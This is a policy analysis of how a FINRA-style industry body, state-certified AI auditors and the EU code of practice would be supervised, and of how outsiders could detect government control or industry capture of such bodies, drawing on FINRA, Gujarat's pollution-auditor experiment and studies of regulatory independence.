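Writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA is unconstitutional and that a FINRA for AI would therefore be unconstitutional too. He extends Alpine's Appointments Clause argument to FINRA's examiners and rule writers, and the foundation has made the same argument in court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

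The courts haven't accepted this so far. Judge Howell rejected Alpine's version of it, and Thomas's agency would have the powers over rules that the appeals courts have required. But Thomas's plan has an extra difficulty, because his method for choosing independent governors requires some to be in place already. He suggests that the statute could name the first group. If a court later decided that the governors were federal officers, those appointments would be invalid, since Congress can't appoint such officers itself. Letting the president or the agency appoint them would solve the legal problem but remove most of the board's independence.

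Cato mainly worries that the government would gradually take over an AI body, as Cato thinks it did with FINRA. Thomas's plan would leave the government less control to gain, because his agency would start with the power to edit rules, a power the SEC did not clearly have until 1975. Under his plan, the sign of a gradual takeover would be the agency using its powers increasingly often.

Cato would split the work among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency with expertise in its subject. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might supervise the body for hacking risks, and the health department the one for biological risks. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum standards. The private bodies would write standards, test and audit. An agency would make any decision to punish a company or keep its model off the market, or would promptly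 review that decision before it took effect.

Splitting the work would make it harder for officials to spare Alder if its model had failed several kinds of test, because they would have to press several bodies. It wouldn't help much if the model had failed only the hospital test, since the president can influence the cybersecurity agency as easily as the Commerce Department. Small specialised bodies might also be easier for a large company to dominate, and Cato concedes that companies could look for the most lenient one. Cato's proposal to leave coercion to the government is stronger. A body that only tested and reported would lose the power to stop Alder but could be much freer to say what it had found.

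### Would it protect the public?

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) accepts a limited role for self-regulatory bodies but not as a substitute for public regulation. He warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

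FINRA's record gives some support to this concern. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year, when SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, so it isn't neutral, but it is still a bad sign that FINRA went a year without using the new power.

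Thomas replies that industry can capture any regulator, and that companies already lobby over AI policy with little public scrutiny. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, which the public and the agency could watch more closely than FINRA's 3,000. Members would also want their rivals inspected. This argument about rivals is persuasive for rules that burden some companies more than others, but less so for a test that delays everyone's releases, which all the members might prefer to weaken. Thomas concedes that each member of such a small group would have great political influence.

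Steele and Thomas disagree only in part, since Thomas would let the agency punish companies itself if the private body failed to. Both would have more objections to a plan that stayed voluntary. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for Hassabis's voluntary start but wanted a precise timetable for making the system compulsory. Without one, companies that benefit from weak tests could keep saying the tests weren't ready.

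Supporters of a FINRA-style body for AI stress that it could act quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) backs such a body partly because AI changes faster than federal agencies write rules. A year earlier, however, the Examiner had published an argument for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a FINRA-style body could work, but they also think its sponsors have left out essential parts. In their commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They would forbid using AI companies' money to write safety standards and have the companies pay for shared testing equipment instead. Institutions such as RAND, a research organisation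 with long experience of classified work, would run the evaluations.

Their funding rule might reduce capture but increase government influence, because someone else would have to pay for the standards. That would most likely be the federal government, which already funds much of RAND's work. Thomas's levy may be a better compromise. The money would still come from industry, but companies couldn't withhold it if they disliked a test. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would pay much of it, since they sell computing power as well as develop models.

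The same commentary's warning about secrecy is harder to answer.

 

A body with early access to every leading model would attract spies, and publishing its results could be dangerous. If officials classified too much, the body could become an arm of the intelligence agencies without being subject to the legal controls that bind them. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore set three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for developers, and classified details of what a model can do. In the hospital example, the public would learn that Alder's model had failed, but the attack methods would stay secret.

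They also want companies to commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that a developer couldn't withdraw either after a bad result. Because the science of testing is immature, they would have the body certify a developer's procedures and monitoring rather than a single test score. Certifying procedures is sensible, but it would make favouritism harder to see, since outsiders can check 12 break-ins against a limit of five more easily than they can judge whether a procedure was adequate.

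Another complaint is that the plans cover too little. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Thomas deliberately leaves job losses and copyright to others. A narrow remit helps protect the body's autonomy, because he would let the agency edit rules only on subjects within that remit. For example, an agency that wanted to control a model's political opinions couldn't easily do so through a body limited to catastrophic risks.

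### Developers left outside

Thomas thinks compliance costs would hardly deter new competitors, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power. He would start by regulating models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that only a handful now reach. The supervising agency would control that threshold, so established members couldn't change it to suit themselves. Hassabis would likewise exempt startups and universities whose models fall below the frontier.

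This answers most, but not all, of the concern about small developers. Suppliers of computing power would pass on the cost of Thomas's levy, so a startup could be paying for a body in which it had no vote. Smaller companies may also be covered later, if the agency replaces the threshold with a test of what models can do.

Open-weight models are a harder case because companies that deploy them would follow rules made by the agency and have no part in the private body. They would have to promise that they hadn't weakened a model's safeguards, and they could use only models from an approved list, which the agency would test at public expense. Public testing would help small firms that couldn't afford their own, but the agency would directly control this part of the market. Hassabis's idea of giving open-source representatives seats on the board would serve these companies better. 李 reports a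 similar fear in the industry that SAFA would shut open-source developers out of writing the standards.

Meta opposes any common body, public or private, according to ETV Bharat. That would avoid both a biased agency and a cartel of rivals. Thomas counters that competition keeps companies from being careful alone. He notes that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee because competitors were "blazing ahead", and that OpenAI cut its testing time before release. The chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care also suggests that companies left to check themselves may not improve. Meta's objection is stronger against a body that its competitors design without it than against one created by Congress, in which Meta would have a vote and a right of appeal.

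## Who would control the private certifiers and auditors of AI?

Developers that dislike a common industry body might prefer a certification scheme, in which each developer deals with a private verifier that audits or certifies the developer or its models against a standard. FINRA does all its regulating within one organisation, but a certification scheme usually splits the work. One party sets the standard, another decides which verifiers are fit to apply it, a verifier does the audit, and the developer pays. Developers don't run the scheme, but both they and officials can influence it at every stage.

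Take Alder, the imaginary developer whose model broke into a simulated hospital network 12 times out of 100 when the limit was five.

| Stage | What a friendly official could do for Alder | What Alder could do for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Raise the limit to 15 break-ins | Lend engineers who argue for an easier test |
| Approving verifiers | Threaten a strict verifier's recognition | Lobby for a lenient verifier to get recognition |
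| Auditing | Deny the verifier's staff security clearances | Give them little time or access |
| Paying | Offer a helpful verifier government contracts | Hire a different verifier next year |
| Publishing the result | Ask for secrecy on security grounds | Cut the embarrassing pages |

An official who disliked Alder could use most of the same methods against it.

California passed two laws on AI verifiers in 2026, and Illinois passed one that makes large developers hire an auditor. The three laws differ considerably in how much influence they give officials and developers.

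| | California's SB 813 | California's AB 1405 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recognises verifiers? | The Government Operations Agency designates them | The same agency registers them | Nobody |
| How can they lose recognition? | Under procedures the agency has yet to write | For any violation of the law, after notice and a chance to respond | They have none to lose |
| Who sees the audit report? | The law has no rule on this | The audited company | The company, while the state and the public get a redacted copy |
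| What does an audit bring? | A court may take it into account | No benefit under this law | It fulfils a legal duty |

### California's voluntary verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the Government Operations Agency, whose head the governor appoints, has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The criteria don't exist yet, so no organization can hold a designation. Applicants must show their qualifications and propose the tests and methods they would use. The agency must also convene working groups on standards that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers and verifiers will therefore help decide what a good audit is, but the agency will decide whom to designate.

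The agency will also write the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that reasonably casts doubt on a verifier's integrity, objectivity or competence. An official annoyed by a finding could try to use the last item, since almost any disputed audit raises some doubt about competence. A court could ask whether the doubt was reasonable. But SB 813 itself doesn't require a hearing or written reasons before a suspension, so much of a verifier's protection depends on the procedures the agency writes.

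For now the threat is weak, because a designation brings few benefits. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and the law creates no certificate for a model that passes. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, having had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This wording applies whether or not the audit went well, so a bad result might help the person suing.

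The first version of the bill offered much more. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. When legislators dropped this protection, they also weakened the state's power over verifiers. If a Californian verifier lost its designation, it could go on auditing and its clients would lose little, unlike a college whose accreditor loses recognition. This could change without a new law if insurers or large customers insisted on designated verifiers.

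### A compulsory register from 2029

AB 1405, signed the same day, will give the agency a stronger threat. From 1 January 2029, under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers, sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" must register. This is an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registering is fairly easy because the law sets no examination. An auditor describes its services, standards and procedures and pays a fee.

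Staying registered could be harder. The agency may adopt further professional standards on independence and competence, and it can remove an auditor for any violation of the law. Even a late update to an auditor's published details could count. An official who wanted to punish an auditor could probably find a pretext for removing it. However, the agency must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal, which is more protection than SB 813 guarantees.

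Licensed accountants have a different supervisor. If the agency thinks an accounting firm has broken the law, it has to refer the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. The agency would therefore find it harder to punish an accounting firm than a specialist AI tester for the same unwelcome audit.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the audited company. The report must describe each deficiency, possible remedies, and anything the auditor couldn't check. Nobody has to publish it or send it to the state, though the agency can ask for information when it investigates a complaint about an auditor. The company can therefore keep the report private, although officials can't easily suppress a report they never see. The law protects an auditor's employees who report the auditor's own violations, but offers no similar protection to those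 who reveal a danger at the client.

Both California laws let the audited company pay its auditor. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, and AB 1405 bars auditors with interests that would impair their independence. But an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the client to come back, and may also want a job there. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months before working for a company they had audited. The final version only stops them from seeking a job there until the audit ends.

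### Illinois makes developers hire an auditor

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring large AI developers to have an independent audit every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says it is the first state to do so, though California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information. The audit requirement covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the White House accord's deadline for hiring external auditors.

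Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays an auditor with "demonstrated competence". Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The Act doesn't create a register of auditors or a procedure for approving them, so state officials can't withdraw approval from an auditor that displeases them. The attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor, could still sue a developer whose auditor wasn't independent.

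Developers also write much of the standard they are audited against. Each must publish a framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the framework is suitable and the developer follows it. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no safety level. If Alder's framework allowed 15 break-ins, the auditor could find that a model with 12 break-ins complied.

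A developer that ignores its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. An honest auditor could give the attorney general the evidence for such a penalty, so developers have another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the materials on the premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions against theft are sensible, but an auditor without copies or notes would struggle to defend a finding the developer disputed.

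Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it can without revealing the secret. But officials normally see the same redacted version as the public, so they can't easily tell whether a missing passage contained attack code or something that would embarrass the developer. A federal official who wanted to keep a finding quiet could ask the developer to remove it on national security grounds, and the state would have trouble checking whether the reason was valid.

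The federal government could also take over from the states entirely. Illinois will let developers follow federal rules instead of its own if its emergency management agency finds that the federal rules require equivalent incident reporting and audits. The rules of a FINRA-style body created by Congress might qualify. Congress could also override the Act before the first audit. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers.

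### The European code of practice

In the European Union, officials have much more control over the standard but let developers choose their own evaluators. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice sets out how to fulfil them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, picked 13 independent experts to draft the code, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics and others. The experts published it on 10 July 2025, and on 1 August the Commission and a board of national representatives judged it adequate.

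The Commission therefore chose the drafters and then helped to judge their work. If it had found the code inadequate, it could have written common rules itself under the Act. The drafters had much the same reason as FINRA to consider what their supervisor would accept. Industry also had some influence, and campaign groups complained that large developers could meet the drafters in separate workshops.

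A developer that signs the code can show that it meets its legal duties by following it. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing doesn't give a developer immunity, or even the legal presumption of compliance that a formal European standard would provide. A developer that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance some other way and can expect more questions. In either case, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

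These benefits didn't persuade every company to sign in full. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but neither had to leave the European market.

Private evaluators have only a supporting role under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they search and find nobody qualified. The developer picks the evaluator and sends its own report on the model to the AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. That power should discourage developers from hiring a lenient evaluator, though it also gives officials a way to single out a company they dislike. The Illinois and California laws create no similar check.

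### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Rules against conflicts of interest may not be enough if the client still chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards were good on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

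In practice the system worked badly. Some factories could buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than it usually cost to take and analyse the samples, so auditors were often not taking all the measurements they reported. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator to see whether different incentives would help. It covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. Half of them, chosen at random, entered a new system with four changes:

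- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Technical staff from another organisation repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning the factory.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

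In the old system, 29% of audits falsely showed that a factory's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of these audits gave readings just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people.

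The factories then cut their emissions modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

All the factories in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some separate evidence that paying for accuracy helped, but they warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Still, California and Illinois let the client choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat did when its system failed, and their rules against conflicts of interest are much like Gujarat's. Neither state limits how many years an auditor can keep the same client. Boeing's in-house certifiers were in an even weaker position because they depended on the company for promotion.

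The researchers promoted their findings to the EPA as well as to Indian agencies, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which funds such studies. The findings would be harder to apply to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney a week or two later, and could also repeat the hospital test on Alder's model and compare its count with the reported 12 break-ins. But auditors in Illinois must also judge whether a developer has given its senior safety staff enough authority, and two honest auditors might well disagree about that.

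### Independence from the client and from the government

The Gujarat experiment tested whether auditors would tell the truth about their clients. The regulator helped design the new system and wanted accurate readings, so the experiment did not show whether the auditors would have defied a government official who asked them to pass a favoured factory.

Assigning auditors by an honest lottery would help against both kinds of pressure, because neither Alder nor an official could choose Alder's auditor. Paying auditors from a central pool frees them from the client but makes them depend on whoever controls the pool.

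The threat of losing recognition has the same problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. A verifier expects to earn $40 million from all its clients over the next few years, including $5 million from Alder. If it reports that Alder's model failed, Alder will leave and the verifier will lose the $5 million. If it hides the failure, there is a 20% chance that a repeat test will expose it, and the verifier would then lose its recognition and the whole $40 million. Hiding the failure therefore costs the verifier $8 million on average, compared with $5 million for reporting it, so it does better to be honest.

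Now suppose the official who controls recognition wants the failure hidden. If the verifier thinks refusing would bring a one-in-four chance of losing its recognition, refusing has an expected cost of at least $10 million. The verifier would do better to hide the failure and risk the repeat test. If the same official also controls the repeat tests, hiding the failure may carry no risk.

Making recognition more valuable gives verifiers a stronger reason both to be honest about their clients and to obey whoever grants the recognition. A legislature could reduce the pressure to obey by having different organisations grant recognition and run repeat tests, and by requiring a hearing and published reasons before a verifier loses recognition. California has done part of this in AB 1405.

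### Would several verifiers be safer than one?

If only one organisation can certify AI models, an official or a powerful company has to win over only that organisation, and a developer treated unfairly by it has nowhere else to go. With several certifiers, the developer can ask for a second opinion. If two certifiers reach opposite results on the same model, outsiders learn that something may be wrong.

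But the government can replace one of several verifiers much more easily than it can replace a monopoly such as FINRA. An agency with five AI verifiers could drop the most troublesome one and send its clients to the other four. The agency could use this power to remove a careless verifier, but also to punish one that was only inconvenient.

The best-documented danger of competition is leniency. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state limited garages' prices, so they may have competed on leniency partly because they couldn't compete much on price.

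Credit ratings show a similar pattern. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch gained business from its two larger rivals, those rivals gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

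An AI verifier could be under more pressure to pass its clients than a garage that inspects cars. A garage that fails one car loses one driver among hundreds, but a verifier with four developers as clients could lose a quarter of its income by failing one model.

Reputation might have the opposite effect. A developer selling to hospitals or banks may want a verifier known for strictness, since a pass from a lenient one would not reassure its customers. This works only if customers can tell strict verifiers from lenient ones, which would be hard under AB 1405 because it lets the client keep the report private. Customers should be able to learn more from the redacted reports in Illinois.

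Gujarat's lottery suggests a compromise, in which several verifiers exist but developers can't choose among them. A verifier would then gain no clients by being lenient, and a developer would have less reason to fear depending on a single organisation. Each assignment could last two or three years so that the verifier has time to get to know the developer's systems.

The small number of frontier developers limits how well this would work. Suppose three verifiers share 12 developers, four each, and one developer in five deserves to fail. An honest verifier would still pass all four clients about 41% of the time, so passing every client in one year would be weak evidence of leniency. Some verifiers would also have to refuse assignments because they had advised the developer or hired its former staff. Someone must decide which verifiers enter the lottery, and an agency that admitted only friendly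 ones could get the results it wanted even from a fair draw.

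## What evidence would reveal control or censorship?

If a supervisor never vetoes a private body's proposals, it may be willing to let the body decide, or the body may propose only what the supervisor would accept. The formal decisions look the same in both cases. To tell which is happening, outsiders need to know what the body considered before each proposal and how it behaved when the supervisor's wishes changed.

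### The rule of anticipated reactions

In the 1930s, the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the general pattern behind anticipatory compliance the "rule of anticipated reactions". His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could recall only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked most of the influence. Officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to a policy, so they rarely adopted one they would have to reverse.

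Friedrich concluded that even one visible reversal suggests that whoever forced it also influences many other decisions. If the SEC openly rewrote a single FINRA rule, FINRA's staff might well consider the SEC's reaction when drafting all the others. But the rewrite could also mean that FINRA had failed to consider the SEC's wishes or had decided to ignore them.

A supervisor can also be well informed without appearing to pay attention. McCubbins's *Abdication or Delegation?* distinguishes two ways for Congress to oversee agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for misconduct themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for someone to complain, which takes less effort and directs them to problems that voters care about. An agency could supervise a private body in the same way, relying on member companies to report problems. The companies' complaints to the agency are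 therefore useful evidence.

McCubbins considers anticipation partly good because it lets elected politicians influence officials without checking everything they do. If the SEC publishes its expectations and FINRA meets them without being forced, supervision is working as intended. Anticipation is worrying when a body acts on wishes that an official couldn't defend in public, such as a wish to spare a friendly company.

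### Four explanations of one decision

If the private body in the earlier imaginary hospital test raised the limit from five break-ins to 15, Alder's model, with 12, would now pass. The body might have raised it because of government control, industry capture, honest agreement or legal obligation.

| Explanation | When would the change come? | In which direction? | Who would benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
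| Government control | After contact with officials, or after new officials take over | Whatever officials want, stricter or looser | Companies that officials currently favour |
| Industry capture | After lobbying, or when a rule becomes expensive for members | Usually looser for members, sometimes stricter for outsiders | Large members, whoever is in office |
| Honest agreement | After new evidence or a better argument | Wherever the evidence points | Nobody in particular, since similar models get similar results |
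| Legal obligation | After a statute, ruling or formal order, and by its deadline | As far as the law requires and no further | Only those whom the law itself treats differently |

Timing alone is weak evidence. If the body changed the limit a week after an official called, the official may have threatened it, or may have shared a study showing that the simulated network was unrealistically easy to break into.

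Comparing how the body treats different companies is often more useful. If Birch's model also broke in 12 times and the body still failed it, honest agreement is hard to believe. The remaining explanations are control and capture, and an election might help to tell them apart. A captured body would probably keep favouring its largest members under a new president, while a controlled body would start favouring different companies.

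Legal obligation seems the easiest explanation to check, because anyone can read the law. Checking whether the body did only what the law required, by the date the law set, is better than reading the law alone, because people don't always obey it. Yackee (2019) notes that scholars have done almost no empirical work on whether agencies obey clear commands from Congress.

Most decisions have several causes. To show control, it is enough to show that the body would have decided differently if the official had wanted something else.

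### How much should a piece of evidence count?

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. The example below uses invented numbers to compare control with autonomy.

Suppose a supervisor has vetoed none of a body's 100 proposals. If the body is autonomous and the supervisor usually defers to it, each proposal might have a 0.1% chance of a veto, so the chance of no vetoes would be 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If the supervisor controls the body, the body will usually guess what the supervisor wants, but not always. Each proposal might then have a 0.2% chance of a veto, and the chance of no vetoes would be 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%.

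The likelihood ratio is 82% divided by 90%, or about 0.9. A ratio of 1 would leave an observer's suspicion of control unchanged, so this clean record lowers it only slightly. Someone who began with a 20% suspicion would start from odds of 1 to 4, multiply them by 0.9, and end with a suspicion of about 18%.

Suppose an official privately objects to a draft and the body drops it within two weeks. A controlled body might do this 60% of the time. An autonomous one might do it 10% of the time, because it sometimes finds an objection persuasive or was about to drop the draft anyway. Dropping the draft is therefore six times as likely if the body is controlled, so seeing it happen would raise a 20% probability of control to 60%.

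| Evidence | Probability under control | Probability under autonomy | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion of control, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vetoes in 100 proposals | 82% | 90% | 0.9 | 18% |
| Body drops a draft soon after a private objection | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| The same, just after a real attack on a hospital | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Body keeps its draft despite a private objection | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 10% |

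An outside event can make an autonomous body look controlled. Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital. The next day, an official objects to three of the body's draft rules, and the body drops all three within two weeks. Someone who overlooked the attack might treat each decision as separate evidence with a ratio of 6, multiply the three ratios to get 216, and be 98% sure of control. But the attack gave the official and the body the same reason to reconsider all three drafts, so even an autonomous body would probably have dropped them. The three decisions therefore amount to little more than one piece of evidence, and a single ratio of 1.5 raises the suspicion of control only to 27%.

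A hospital attack should make a safety body stricter, so it wouldn't explain why the body dropped drafts that would have tightened its test. An observer could also check whether the body dropped similar drafts that no official had mentioned. If it did, officials' objections probably made little difference.

Another mistake is to look only at cases that seem suspicious. Reporters are much more likely to look for a telephone call from an official when a body reverses itself than when nothing happens. Suppose an official objected to ten unrelated drafts and the body dropped one. For a reporter who knew only about that draft, the evidence would favour control by 6 to 1. The whole record would favour autonomy by roughly 250 to 1, because the body refused the other nine times.

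### What happens when the supervisor changes

A safety body may comply with what it expects its supervisor to want without being contacted, in which case records of private contacts can't reveal the compliance. It may still be revealed if the body's decisions shift when the supervisor's preferences change, as a study of Congress and the FTC shows.

In the 1970s the FTC pursued oil companies, cereal makers, undertakers and advertisers of children's products. Congress seldom held hearings on the agency, and many people thought it had escaped control. Weingast and Moran (1982), in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, pointed out that hearings would also be rare if the FTC was already doing what Congress wanted. So they tested whether the FTC's choice of cases followed the views of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it.

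They measured those views with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gave to each senator. The scores alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under newer consumer laws, such as the one on disclosing the cost of loans, when the subcommittee's scores were higher. When the scores were lower, it brought a larger share under older laws, such as those on labelling fur and wool.

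After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. The subcommittee's average score fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC continued its consumer campaigns, and in 1979 Congress attacked the agency in public hearings. Over the next two years Congress stopped some of its most controversial work. Weingast and Moran concluded that a new subcommittee was reversing the policies of the old one, which had encouraged the FTC's activism.

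Their evidence is good but incomplete. The statistics end in 1976, just before the largest change in the subcommittee, so they could only predict how the FTC's cases would respond. They attribute the FTC's persistence to cases already under way and to its chairman, who had worked for the old committee, but it might equally show that the agency had some independence. The consumer movement could also have influenced senators and the FTC separately, just as the hospital attack influenced both the official and the safety body. According to a set of study notes, *Moe: Congressional Controls of the Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that such theories show how Congress could control an agency but assume that it does.

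Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that public hearings change agencies' behaviour considerably, because legislators can follow them with sanctions. Comparing what a body did before and after a hearing, as well as before and after a change of overseers, could therefore help reveal control.

The same method could work for a private body. Researchers would record what the supervisor wanted before and after its leaders changed, then check whether the body's drafts, cases and findings changed to match without any new evidence. Two changes in opposite directions would be more convincing than one, because a gradual trend, such as falling testing costs, might explain why a body became stricter under one administration but not why it became more lenient under the next.

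### Measuring formal and practical independence

Political scientists have also tried to score regulators' independence. Fabrizio Gilardi built an index from what the law says about a regulator's leadership terms, relations with politicians, finances, internal organisation and powers. A regulator scores higher if its head has a long term and politicians can't easily dismiss the head or overturn its decisions. Gilardi (2005) applied the index to 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries and found that economic regulators, especially those for utilities, scored higher than regulators of areas such as food safety and the environment.

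Martino Maggetti developed a measure of how independent regulators are in practice. To score independence from politicians, he considered how often they met the regulator's officials, how often people moved between politics and the regulator, whether appointments were partisan, and how much politicians influenced budgets and decisions. He scored independence from the regulated companies separately, asking, for example, whether board members also worked in the industry and whether the regulator had enough money to do its job.

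*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) compared measures of formal and practical independence for 16 regulators and found a weak link that could easily have been due to chance. Differences in formal independence accounted for only about 5% of the differences in practical independence. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less so. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) also examined how far the two diverge, and the 2010 paper cites Maggetti's finding that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

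A larger study, *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012), found that legal independence matters somewhat more. It covered the terms of 321 chief executives at 87 Western European regulators. Its measure of political interference combined how often a regulator's chief executive changed within six months of a change of government with how quickly chief executives turned over in general. This measure had almost no simple correlation with formal independence (0.03). Once the study controlled for the strength of the rule of law and the number of parties or institutions that had to agree before government could act, formal independence had a modest positive effect on independence in practice, though the rule of law mattered much more.

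After Greece's government changed in March 2004, the new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator. In Portugal, ministers declined to reappoint the head of the competition authority after he argued with them over his tough treatment of former state companies.

Departures are an imperfect sign, however. A chief executive may last because politicians respect the regulator's independence, or because the chief executive always obeys them. To address this, Hanretty and Koop examined the 26 chief executives who had served at least 12 years. Eighteen worked at regulators where no change of government had led to a quick change of chief executive. Hanretty and Koop took this as a sign that the eighteen weren't subservient, although someone who obeyed every government would also survive changes of government. The result also depends partly on the six-month limit. When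 they extended it to nine or twelve months, the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

The PCAOB shows how much such a limit can matter for a single body. William Duhnke was removed in June 2021, within six months of a new president taking office. Erica Williams left in July 2025, almost exactly six months after the next change of president, so a few days could decide whether her departure counted.

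The indices also suit private bodies poorly because they were designed for government agencies. Gilardi's index measures only independence from politicians. A regulator scores higher if industry fees fund its work, so FINRA would do well on this item, even though that funding is why its critics worry about capture.

In *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies* (2012), Hanretty and Koop used data on 175 agencies worldwide and argued that earlier indices had conceptual as well as statistical flaws. Their own index gives the source of funding very little weight, because it did little to separate more independent regulators from less independent ones. They also dropped the question of who appoints the head and the board, because the answers didn't fit well with the rest of the index. For a private body, however, the power to appoint the board may be its most important legal protection.

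Maggetti also found that regulators with little independence from politicians tended to have more independence from industry. But a private body drawn from the industry could have little independence from either if officials and large companies wanted the same thing.

### Which records to seek

An index can suggest which bodies to investigate, but investigators need records to explain a particular decision. The records below are ranked by how well they distinguish between the four explanations and how hard they are to alter afterwards. The ranking is a judgement, and a very good example of a lower item can be more informative than a poor example of a higher one.

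| Record | What would suggest control or censorship? | What else could explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents and sworn testimony from a lawsuit | Staff write that they are dropping a finding to please an official | A lawyer has quoted one message out of context |
| 2. Successive drafts, with dates | A conclusion disappears without any new evidence | The authors found a mistake |
| 3. Complete logs of contacts | The body often changes course after officials object, and seldom otherwise | An outside event prompted both |
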